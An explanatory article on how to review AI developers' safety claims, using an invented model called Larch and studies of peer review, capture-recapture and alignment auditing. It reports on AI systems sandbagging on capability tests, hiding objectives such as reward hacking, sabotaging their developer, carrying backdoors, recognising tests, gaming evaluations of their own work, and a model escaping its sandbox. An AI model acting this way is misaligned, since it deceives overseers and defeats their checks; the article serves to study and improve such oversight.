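# How to review claims that an AI system is safe: peer review, structured challenge, red teams, replication, adversarial collaboration and bounties

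## What is a claim that an AI system is safe, and how can it be wrong?

A safety claim is a statement that a given AI system, in a given use, poses no more than an acceptable risk of a given harm. Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish such claims with supporting reasons, and rely on them when deciding whether to keep training a model, use it internally or release it. Those reasons can be wrong. Colleagues, outside experts, hired attackers and people seeking bounties have all looked for errors in them, and other fields, notably medicine and security engineering, have measured how often such checking succeeds. How much it would find in an AI developer's argument depends first on what the developer is claiming and how that kind of claim can fail.

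### What a safety claim has to specify

Nobody can check the claim "this model is safe", because it doesn't specify what would count as a counterexample. A checkable claim names the system (the model plus any filters and monitoring around it), the setting in which people use it, the harm, the acceptable level of risk, and the period the claim covers. Engineers in older industries already work this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes its definition of a safety case from safety engineering, and that definition covers a system that is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with posing no unacceptable risk, which means somebody still has to choose the limit.

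Small changes to these entries can turn a true claim into a false one. A developer can offer a model through an API, which lets customers send requests to the developer's own computers, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so a claim that rests on safeguards may be true of the model behind the API but false once the weights are published. The entries also interact, so an assessment may cover a model in internal use for one harm but not for another. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to models that OpenAI has released, but to models in internal use only in some cases, and then for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

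For example, the developer of an invented chat model called Larch claims there is a less than 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will give anyone without scientific training decisive help in making a biological weapon during the six months after release, when used through the public app with its safeguards on. This claim includes all five entries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which sorts the claims, arguments and evidence found in earlier work, would class it as constrained, meaning that the system is safe only under certain conditions. Other claims are unconditional or are based on the model's capabilities.

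### Safety cases, risk reports and test results

So far Larch's developer has only made a claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Larch's safety case has three steps.

1. A classifier, a smaller model that reads every exchange and blocks the dangerous ones, stops nearly everything. The developer sent 2,000 dangerous requests and 12 got a useful answer. That is 0.6%, under the 1% that the case allows.
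2. What slips through does not help a novice much. Twenty novices with Larch and twenty with only a search engine spent a day writing plans, and graders scored the two groups about equally.
3. Five biosecurity specialists looked at both results and put the remaining chance below 1 in 1,000.

The counts, scores and estimates are the evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects them to the claim, including parts the developer may never have written down, such as the assumption that a leak of 0.6% is too small to matter. Larch's evidence is empirical in the first two steps and expert judgement in the third. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also lists comparative evidence, which comes from benchmarks, and mechanistic evidence, which explains why a model behaves as it does, but Larch's developer has neither.

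A bare test result, such as "12 of 2,000 requests got through", includes no argument about how much risk follows from it. A risk report is a developer's written assessment of how much risk its models pose, and it need not argue that a set threshold is met. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the term for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because they were describing the level of risk as they saw it, without arguing that Anthropic had reached a level fixed in advance. They judged the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible.

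In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A safety case would then have to address whether "low" is still under the limit, whereas a risk report can record the change without doing so.

Anthropic now publishes risk reports regularly. Its February 2026 report was the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling catastrophic risk. OpenAI took a different approach after an accident. According to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it, and OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts. On September 28, OpenAI published guidelines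 titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI describes that as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

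卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety case for a training run. The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Another staff member then writes a dissent report, identifying holes in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

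OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. So at these two companies, reviewers will mostly find risk reports and partial documentation, and will often have to reconstruct the argument before they can test it.

### Six ways to be wrong

Suppose that Larch's claim is false, and the chance of decisive help is far above 1 in 1,000.

The most mundane explanation is a mistake in the data or the arithmetic. Suppose the classifier crashed on 20 of the 2,000 requests and let the answers through, but the script that tallied the results counted each crash as a block. The true leak rate is then 32 in 2,000, or 1.6%, and step one fails by its own standard. Mistakes like this do get published. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that accompanied the model's release, first gave a benchmark score as 70.7% instead of 70.6%. Anthropic's *System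 Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, attributed a quotation from Opus 4.6 to the later model. Anthropic corrected both errors, and neither looks likely to change a safety conclusion, though a tenth of a point would matter to a claim that close to its limit.

An inference can be faulty even when the numbers behind it are correct. Larch's 0.6% leak rate is per request, but Larch's claim is about people, who can try again. If every attempt has an independent 0.6% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts gets at least one useful answer with probability 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. After 400 attempts it is about 91%. These figures are rough because real attempts aren't independent (a user learns from refusals, and a filter that catches one phrasing probably catches similar ones). But the step from requests to people still needs an argument about retries, and Larch's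 case has none. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this general type of objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which found that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

A safety claim can be wrong before any test begins if the people making it overlook a hazard. Everyone who worked on Larch's case pictured a novice typing into the public app, and nobody asked who else could reach the model or how. Anthropic had a real gap of a similar kind, which even a flawless test of its public app would not have revealed. In May 2025 it first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with the models. The Next Web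 reported that roughly 50,000 people had that access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

Developers sometimes set aside a known hazard because of a judgement that may not remain true. WDBO reported that Anthropic directed the safeguards on its older models mostly at novices because it considered models such as Claude Opus 4 well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Testing with novices won't show whether such a judgement is wrong. Similarly, Larch's claim could be literally true even if the model were dangerous when used by trained people.

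A test can also fail to represent real use. The developer's staff wrote Larch's 2,000 requests, each a single blunt question in English. People who badly want something from a chat model rephrase, switch languages, upload files, split the task into harmless-looking pieces and come back the next day. The twenty novices had one day and no wish to build a weapon, while someone who did want to build one might have months.

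The examples so far assume that everyone is honest, but the developer or the model might conceal something. The developer might draw up three sets of requests, measure leaks of 0.6%, 2% and 3%, and publish only the first result. The model might sandbag, which means performing below its real ability on a test. If Larch's case had also relied on a poor virology score with the safeguards off, sandbagging would have made that score worthless. Developers take this possibility seriously enough to argue against it at length. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues, as one of its main claims, that the model cannot undermine the assessment of its own alignment. The report separately discusses the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and evaluation awareness, which is the ability to tell a test from real use.

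Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them, developers should also track whether a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Concealment is hard to tell apart from a merely unrepresentative test in such a model, because the score is the same whether the model is hiding something or has only learned to be careful when a prompt looks artificial.

A claim can also be true in January and false by April because the system has changed since the test. Students complain that Larch refuses to help with biology homework, so the developer loosens the classifier, and in the same week it adds web search. The 2,000-request test no longer describes the app that students use. This is why a claim should state how long it is valid, and why that period should end early if the system changes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits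 under EU rules to reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Six months is a long time in this field. The pilot report by Bowman and colleagues came out in late October 2025 but described the risks of that summer. It dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when drafting began, and only briefly discussed later models.

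Each of these errors takes different evidence to find. Anyone who reads the document can notice that it ignores retries, but finding the miscounted crashes requires the raw logs. The two unpublished sets of requests will probably stay hidden unless someone inside the company mentions them. Only someone who tries the current app will learn that its filter has become looser.

### Why safety claims are harder to check than most

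A safety claim is a claim that something is absent, whereas most scientific claims are that something is present, such as a drug's effect on blood pressure. If even one novice got a working recipe from Larch, that would put the developer's estimate in serious doubt. But if reviewers find nothing in a month, the result is equally consistent with the model being safe and with the reviewers having looked in the wrong places.

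The company making the claim also benefits if it is accepted, because the company can then release the model or continue training. Drug companies have the same interest in their own trials, but a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that the frontier AI laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and argued for independent verification (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency but adds that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

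Much of the evidence is also confidential. Anthropic redacted a whole appendix of its February 2026 risk report, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a section on publication and redactions. The two teams that reviewed the 2025 pilot, one internal and one from METR, both saw evidence omitted from the published version. The August 2026 report disclosed an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, so the public cannot try it. Some of this secrecy seems reasonable. If Larch's developer published the 12 requests that got through, it would give novices the help that the claim says they cannot get. Readers therefore have to trust either the count or someone who has seen the requests.

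Six methods of review are candidates for the job:

- In expert review, specialists read the argument and its evidence and report what they think is wrong, as a journal's peer reviewers do.
- In a structured challenge, reviewers set out specific reasons to doubt the case (defeaters) and may build an argument of their own that it does not justify its conclusion (a counter-case).
- A red team, made up of people or AI systems, tries to make the system fail and leaves the documents to others.
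- A bounty is a reward that the developer or a third party offers to anyone who finds a qualifying flaw.
- Replication repeats a test with new data or a new set-up to see whether the result holds, while reanalysis works through the original data again.
- In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about the claim design a study together and agree on their predictions before they run it.

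## How can a review method be tested, and what does a clean review prove?

Any of these six methods will sometimes pass a flawed safety case, and the reviews themselves can't show how often. The usual way to estimate this is to test reviewers on material with known flaws.

### Planted errors

An organiser can test a review method by deliberately adding flaws to a document, program or model and giving it to reviewers who don't know what the flaws are. The detection rate is the share of those flaws that the reviewers find. If the organiser adds ten errors to Larch's safety case and a reviewer reports three, that reviewer's detection rate is 30%. Ten errors is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Researchers have run experiments like this with medical manuscripts, software and AI models.

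The false alarm rate, the share of sound claims that a review wrongly faults, takes more work to measure. The organiser knows the ten planted errors are there but can't be equally sure that everything else is right. If the reviewer also objects to an eleventh passage, somebody has to check whether the objection is correct before counting it as a false alarm. Some tests don't measure false alarms, so a reviewer who objects to every line gets a perfect score.

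A single detection rate also averages over different kinds of error. A reviewer who catches nearly every arithmetic slip in Larch's case may never ask who else can access the model. The rate that matters is the one for the kind of flaw that would invalidate the claim.

### What a clean review proves

Suppose a reviewer reads Larch's safety case and finds nothing wrong. The chance that the case is flawed anyway follows from Bayes' rule:

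P(flaw | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance of a flaw before the review, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The numerator is the chance that the case has a flaw and the reviewer misses it. The denominator adds the chance that the case is sound and the reviewer passes it, which gives the total chance of a clean review.

For example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 safety cases have a flaw (p = 0.3), and that a reviewer finds 30% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. The reviewer catches 90 of the flawed cases and passes the other 210, along with all 700 sound ones. Of the 910 cases that pass, 210 are flawed, so a clean review lowers the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 23%. If the reviewer instead found 90% of flaws, only 30 flawed cases would pass, and the chance of a flaw after a clean review would be 4%.

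A developer who can't find a reviewer with a 90% chance of catching a given flaw might hire three with a 30% chance each. If they fail independently, all three miss the flaw with probability 0.7³, or 34%, and three clean reviews leave a 13% chance of a flaw. Matching the 90% reviewer would take seven of them. But if the three have the same blind spots, the second and third find only what the first found, and the chance of a flaw stays at 23%, the same as after one clean review.

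Real reviewers probably fall in between. Suppose half of all flaws are invisible to everyone with a certain training, and each reviewer finds 60% of the other half. Each reviewer still finds 30% of all flaws, but three clean reviews now leave a 19% chance that a flaw remains, and a hundred would leave an 18% chance. After the first few, more reviewers with the same training add almost nothing.

All these figures assume no false alarms. If a reviewer faults sound cases as often as flawed ones, a clean review provides no information and the 30% does not change. If the reviewer faults sound cases more often than flawed ones, a clean review is evidence that the case is flawed.

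Nobody has measured p for AI safety claims, so people will disagree about its starting value. Somebody who starts at 5% ends at just under 4% after a clean review by the 30% reviewer, and at about 0.5% after one by the 90% reviewer. But even a modest chance of a flaw can make the risk much higher than a developer claims. Larch's developer puts the risk of decisive help below 1 in 1,000. If the true risk is 1 in 50 whenever the safety case is flawed, a 23% chance of a flaw alone contributes about 4.6 in 1,000, several times the claimed limit. After a clean review by the 90% reviewer, the contribution is about 0.8 in 1,000.

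### Reviewers who miss the same things

How much three reviewers add over one depends on how much their mistakes overlap. AI models are now cheap enough to use as reviewers by the dozen, but their mistakes overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using another measure of similarity. If this trend holds, a panel of the best models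 would have unusually similar blind spots.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models (GPT-4o, a Claude and a Gemini) on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If forecasts are about equally accurate, averaging three whose errors correlate at 0.77 reduces the variance of the error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts. For three people whose errors correlate at 0.2, the equivalent is about 2.1 independent forecasts. GPT-4o is now an old model, and given the trend that Kim and colleagues found, newer models' errors are probably more alike.

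Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used a test closer to reviewing than quiz questions or forecasts are. It had 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that an AI model had written. Two separate reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by that model plus one by a different company's model found 56.7%. The improvement may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer rather than from variety, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper outside model scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work.

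People also share blind spots, for more ordinary reasons. An outside reviewer who considers only novices using the public app, as Larch's developer did, will miss the same gap.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Planted errors measure how well reviewers do on a test. Capture-recapture is meant to estimate how many flaws reviewers missed in a real document, using the flaws they found. Biologists use the method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see what share of the next catch is marked. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied the method in 1992 to software inspection, in which several people check the same design or code for faults.

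Suppose two reviewers read a safety case separately. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found, so a fair guess is that the second reviewer finds half of all flaws, which would make the total 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6. The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so an estimated 4 remain unfound.

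Numbers this small make the estimate unstable. With 5 flaws in common it would be 24, and with 7 it would be 17. A more serious problem is the assumption that the second reviewer is as likely to find the flaws the first one missed as the flaws the first one found. This fails when some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the case has 10 obvious flaws that each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 30 subtle ones that each finds 10% of the time. Each list will contain about 11 flaws on average, with 6.7 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 18 instead of 40. The estimate is too low because the overlap consists almost entirely of obvious flaws. It also leaves out any flaws that neither reviewer could find.

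Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that software inspections don't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the method underestimates the faults that remain. They propose a correction based on experience from earlier inspections, but nobody yet has that experience for AI safety cases. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that it underestimates substantially.

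The estimate can also be too high if reviewers divide up the document, because their lists will then hardly overlap. Reviewers using this method should each read the whole document and hand in their lists before they talk to each other. Shared blind spots lower the estimate, so an estimate of 4 unfound flaws is a good reason to keep looking, and even an estimate of 0 is only a weak reason to stop.

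### Auditing games on AI models

Researchers have also planted flaws in AI models. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden problem, and a second team investigates without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave four human teams a model with a concealed objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. Three teams identified the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. But the model in that game always had a flaw. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, contrast this with their own problem, in which the auditor doesn't know whether anything is wrong and false alarms count as errors.

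*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with other researchers. The auditors received five models. Two were sandbagging on at least one of a set of capability tests. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd habits that could look suspicious. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the first round. They had the models' weights and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes (simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception), but they couldn't train the models.

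The reviewers classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged one of the two sandbaggers, but they also put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three benign models. They cleared the other sandbagger, and it was the only model they were confident should be deployed.

In the second round, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on a few correct answers to see whether its score jumped. This exposed the sandbagger they had cleared, and they withdrew one of their false accusations. But they also lost confidence in the sandbagger they had caught in the first round, so they finished with two of the five models correctly classified. They caught one of the two sandbaggers in each round, and wrongly accused all three benign models in the first round and two in the second. In both rounds, a model they cleared was more likely to be sandbagging than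 one picked at random from the five.

Taylor and colleagues rightly say that a test with one team and so few models can't establish a detection rate. The auditors also ran short of time. Later analysis suggested that training the second sandbagger on the right task would probably have exposed it. The same kind of training, using a single correct answer, restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving which models were doing it.

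Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got better results on an easier problem in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. Anthropic had cited such audits in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk as evidence that its models were unlikely to sabotage it. The test used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a researcher who has a similar role in the real audits had two hours to judge the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the revealing conversations were lost among thousands of others. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations that had scored worst.

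The saboteurs in this test made no special effort to hide, as the title indicates. Catching three out of three is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still do so about one time in twenty. An audit that wrongly accuses 78% of benign models would also clear two out of two about one time in twenty.

Human teams can't fix this by playing the same game again, because they already know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, training data and interpretability tools (which show parts of what happens inside a model) solved the game of Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many attempts raised the success rate to 42%. If attempts failed independently,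 the chance of at least one success would be 43% in four attempts and 75% in ten, so either the attempts went wrong in similar ways or the pooling step often failed to recognise the right answer. Another agent, which tested for a behaviour that researchers had specified, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The two agents were tested on different models, so the comparison is loose, but checking for a known problem seems much easier than thinking of the problem.

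AuditBench is a larger set of such tests, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses after each investigation. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised that to 58.0%. Tools that look inside the model helped with some models and hurt with others. On one version of a model that was slightly sceptical of AI regulation, for example, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat access alone and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, a clean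 audit would lower a 30% chance of a hidden behaviour to 25%, even with no false alarms.

A scoring rule that allows ten guesses is generous. *Distill to Detect* (2026) is stricter. It counts an audit as successful only if the final report names the exact hidden preference, such as a preference for owls, and gives no credit for noticing that the model seems biased. Detection rates from tests with different scoring rules are not comparable. AuditBench also has no false alarm rate, because all of its models have a planted behaviour.

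Egler and colleagues measured both rates for a different kind of flaw. AI companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), which some could use to remove its safeguards. An AI auditor examined eight harmful fine-tuned models and five benign ones, 20 times each, and scored the risk of each from 0 to 10. The cut-off for flagging a model is a choice, since a lower one catches more harmful models but also flags more benign ones. The table gives the detection rate at two cut-offs.

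| What the auditor could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The customer's training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions, training data and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the training data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
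| The same, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Access made an enormous difference here, which will matter in disputes over what outside assessors may see. But the 1% column is fragile because there were only 100 audits of benign models for each set of tools. That makes 1% a single audit, and one or two high scores could produce the odd drop to 4.2%. If we take the best result at face value and again start from a 30% chance that a model is harmful, a clean audit lowers that chance to 16% and a flagged one raises it to 96%. If only 1 customer in 1,000 were malicious, though, just 5% of flagged models would be harmful, and somebody would have to check the rest.

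An auditor that is allowed to use a tool may not use it well, either. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent left one of the tools unused in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sometimes the agent had the evidence but misread it.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The rate at which reviewers detect planted flaws is useful only if they would detect real flaws in models and safety cases at about the same rate. They could plausibly do better or worse on real flaws.

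Planted flaws may be too easy to find. Each AuditBench model was trained on one narrow behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such training leaves traces that may make the behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually over a model's whole training. Treutlein and colleagues similarly worry that the methods that got their saboteurs to admit what they were doing might work only on models trained in the same way. Real models may also notice that they are being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it is to tell Anthropic's automated audits from real use. Audits for reward hacking scored 4.6% on their measure of realism, which rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real codebases, tools and instructions. The models didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more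 realistic audits. This is mildly reassuring for reward hacking, but it is little evidence about a model that is trying to hide something.

Planted flaws may also be too hard to find. The team that made the sandbagging models was trying to beat the auditors, as a malicious developer might. A model that started to sandbag by accident, or through its own reasoning, might have to plan this in writing, where a monitor could read it. Taylor and colleagues mention this possibility, but also that such a model might instead adapt to the auditors' methods and resist them better than one with a fixed habit.

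TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020, has the longest experience with planted flaws in AI. Teams built detectors for backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears in its input, and the programme tested them on models with planted backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector that worked well for one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed for another, such as language processing. A detection rate from one kind of model is therefore poor evidence about another. The paper also reports that models can develop similar weaknesses without anyone planting them, by learning false shortcuts from their training data (for instance, that cows stand on grass), and that some of the detection methods could help to find these too.

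Sometimes a planted flaw barely shows in a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models before they were used in a new test. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only 7 passed. There may be little to find in the other six, so a test that counts finding nothing in them as a miss could understate the auditor's ability.

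Failure on planted flaws is usually more informative than success. Nobody should rely on an audit to catch careful saboteurs if it misses ones that don't bother to hide, but an audit that catches the obvious ones might still miss the careful ones. The sandbagging game is an exception, since its flaws may have been harder to detect than most natural ones.

Using natural flaws would avoid the problem if enough examples were known. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had five, all runs from a pilot study in which AI agents had gamed the evaluation of their own work without being trained to. AI auditors from three companies each reviewed all five runs and caught every one, and people who read the 15 reports agreed with them. But the auditors' instructions listed four kinds of cheating to look for, based on what had been found in the same pilot study. Tests of this kind can also include only flaws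 that someone has already noticed, so these five may well be easier to notice than most.

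## How many errors do expert reviewers catch, and do AI reviewers catch more?

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial in which 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, received the same three papers. The researchers had added nine major and five minor errors of method to each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

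Individual reviewers varied a lot in how many errors they found. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and the standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors. A reviewer one standard deviation above the average would have found four or five of the nine errors, and a reviewer one standard deviation below it would have found at most one. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a faulty way of deciding which patients get which treatment. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, particularly errors about a study's context.

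Two earlier tests had similar results. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn reported that *BMJ* reviewers found an average of two of the eight weaknesses in a doctored paper. That year, Baxt and colleagues reported that about two thirds of the reviewers of a fictitious manuscript failed to notice that its results didn't support its conclusions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which summarises this literature, reports that reviewers in controlled trials caught between a quarter and a third of errors.

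The *BMJ* reviewers were much better at rejecting flawed papers than at listing their errors. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the trial, gives results for a paper that reviewers read after some of them had been trained. The untrained reviewers found only 2.13 of its nine major errors on average, but 76% of them recommended rejection. A reviewer needs only one good reason to reject a paper, and each of these papers had nine major errors. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing each error, they have only a 4% chance of missing all nine, but a 70% chance of missing the error in a paper that has just one. A safety case that has already been through internal review might well have one serious flaw instead of nine, so the detection rate per error matters more than the rejection rate.

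Reviewers trained through a workshop or a self-taught package found about 3 major errors in that paper, roughly one more than the untrained group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve how well they detect errors.

### Giving reviewers a narrower job

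Changing the task produced a bigger improvement. For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 people who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each took a short online course and then checked one manuscript with COBPeer, a tool that turns eight parts of the standard reporting guideline for trials (on randomisation, blinding and harms, for example) into yes-or-no questions. They also used it to check whether the main outcome in the manuscript was the one the researchers had registered in advance.

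The manuscripts were real submissions to 24 journals, so their flaws were naturally occurring. Pairs of experienced reviewers judged which items each manuscript had reported adequately, and the study treated their judgements as correct. It then compared the novices with the journals' own reviewers, combining the comments from all of a manuscript's reviewers (2.5 on average).

| | Novice with COBPeer | Usual review |
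|---|---|---|
| Incompletely reported items found | 86% | 20% |
| Adequately reported items wrongly faulted | 39% | 23% |
| Switched main outcomes found | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched main outcomes wrongly faulted | 23% | 2% |

The usual reviewers did worse than the table suggests. Over all nine checks, they raised concerns about 19% of the inadequate items and 20% of the adequate ones, so an editor could not use their comments to tell which items were inadequate. The comparison with the novices is harsh, though, because nobody had asked the usual reviewers to check these items, and they also had the rest of the paper to judge. The novices only had to do these checks and knew they were in a study.

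The novices' false alarm rate varied widely by question. When they checked whether a manuscript gave its trial registration, they caught 89% of the failures and wrongly faulted 5% of the adequate reports. When they checked the reporting of harms, they caught 97% of the failures but also faulted 92% of the adequate reports, which is little better than objecting every time. A checklist evidently needs questions that two people would answer the same way.

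Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a checklist probably have little or no effect on how completely papers report their research. COBPeer, by contrast, required users to answer every question before they could finish.

About 30% of the manuscripts had changed their main outcome since registration. This is the same kind of concealment as when Larch's developer measured leaks on three sets of requests and published only the lowest result. Reviewers can catch it only if they have an earlier record to compare with. If the developer had filed its test plan before running the tests, a novice could have noticed the two missing sets in minutes.

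### Reviewers who like the result

In 2010, Emerson and colleagues tested whether a paper's findings affect how hard reviewers look for errors. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from EASE, an association of science editors, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of a trial report. The versions were the same except that one reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference between the treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version. They also gave the identical methods section higher marks in the positive version, and were more likely to recommend publishing that version.

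Reviewers in Emerson's experiment probably went easier on the positive paper because they preferred its result. At a company that wants to release a model, the preferred result is that nothing dangerous turned up. If the bias works the same way there, staff will search an alarming test for mistakes and accept a reassuring one with the same mistakes, even though the reassuring finding is usually a null result (the novices with Larch did no better than the novices with a search engine). Outside critics of the company might do the reverse. Nobody has run Emerson's experiment on safety cases, though it would take little more than two versions of Larch's.

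A developer could reduce the problem by having reviewers assess a test's design before they see its result. Larch's reviewers would then have to judge whether 2,000 blunt requests in English were a fair test before learning that only 12 got through.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Machine learning conferences have mostly measured whether reviewers agree with each other. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had two committees independently review the same 166 submissions, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions and found disagreement on 23%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would disagree on 37.5%, so the real committees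 did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Disagreement puts an upper limit on accuracy. If every paper has a correct decision, one of the two committees is wrong whenever they disagree, so a disagreement rate of 26% means that the committees are wrong at least 13% of the time on average. But agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. Two reviewers who check the arithmetic in Larch's safety case but overlook retries will agree with each other and both be wrong.

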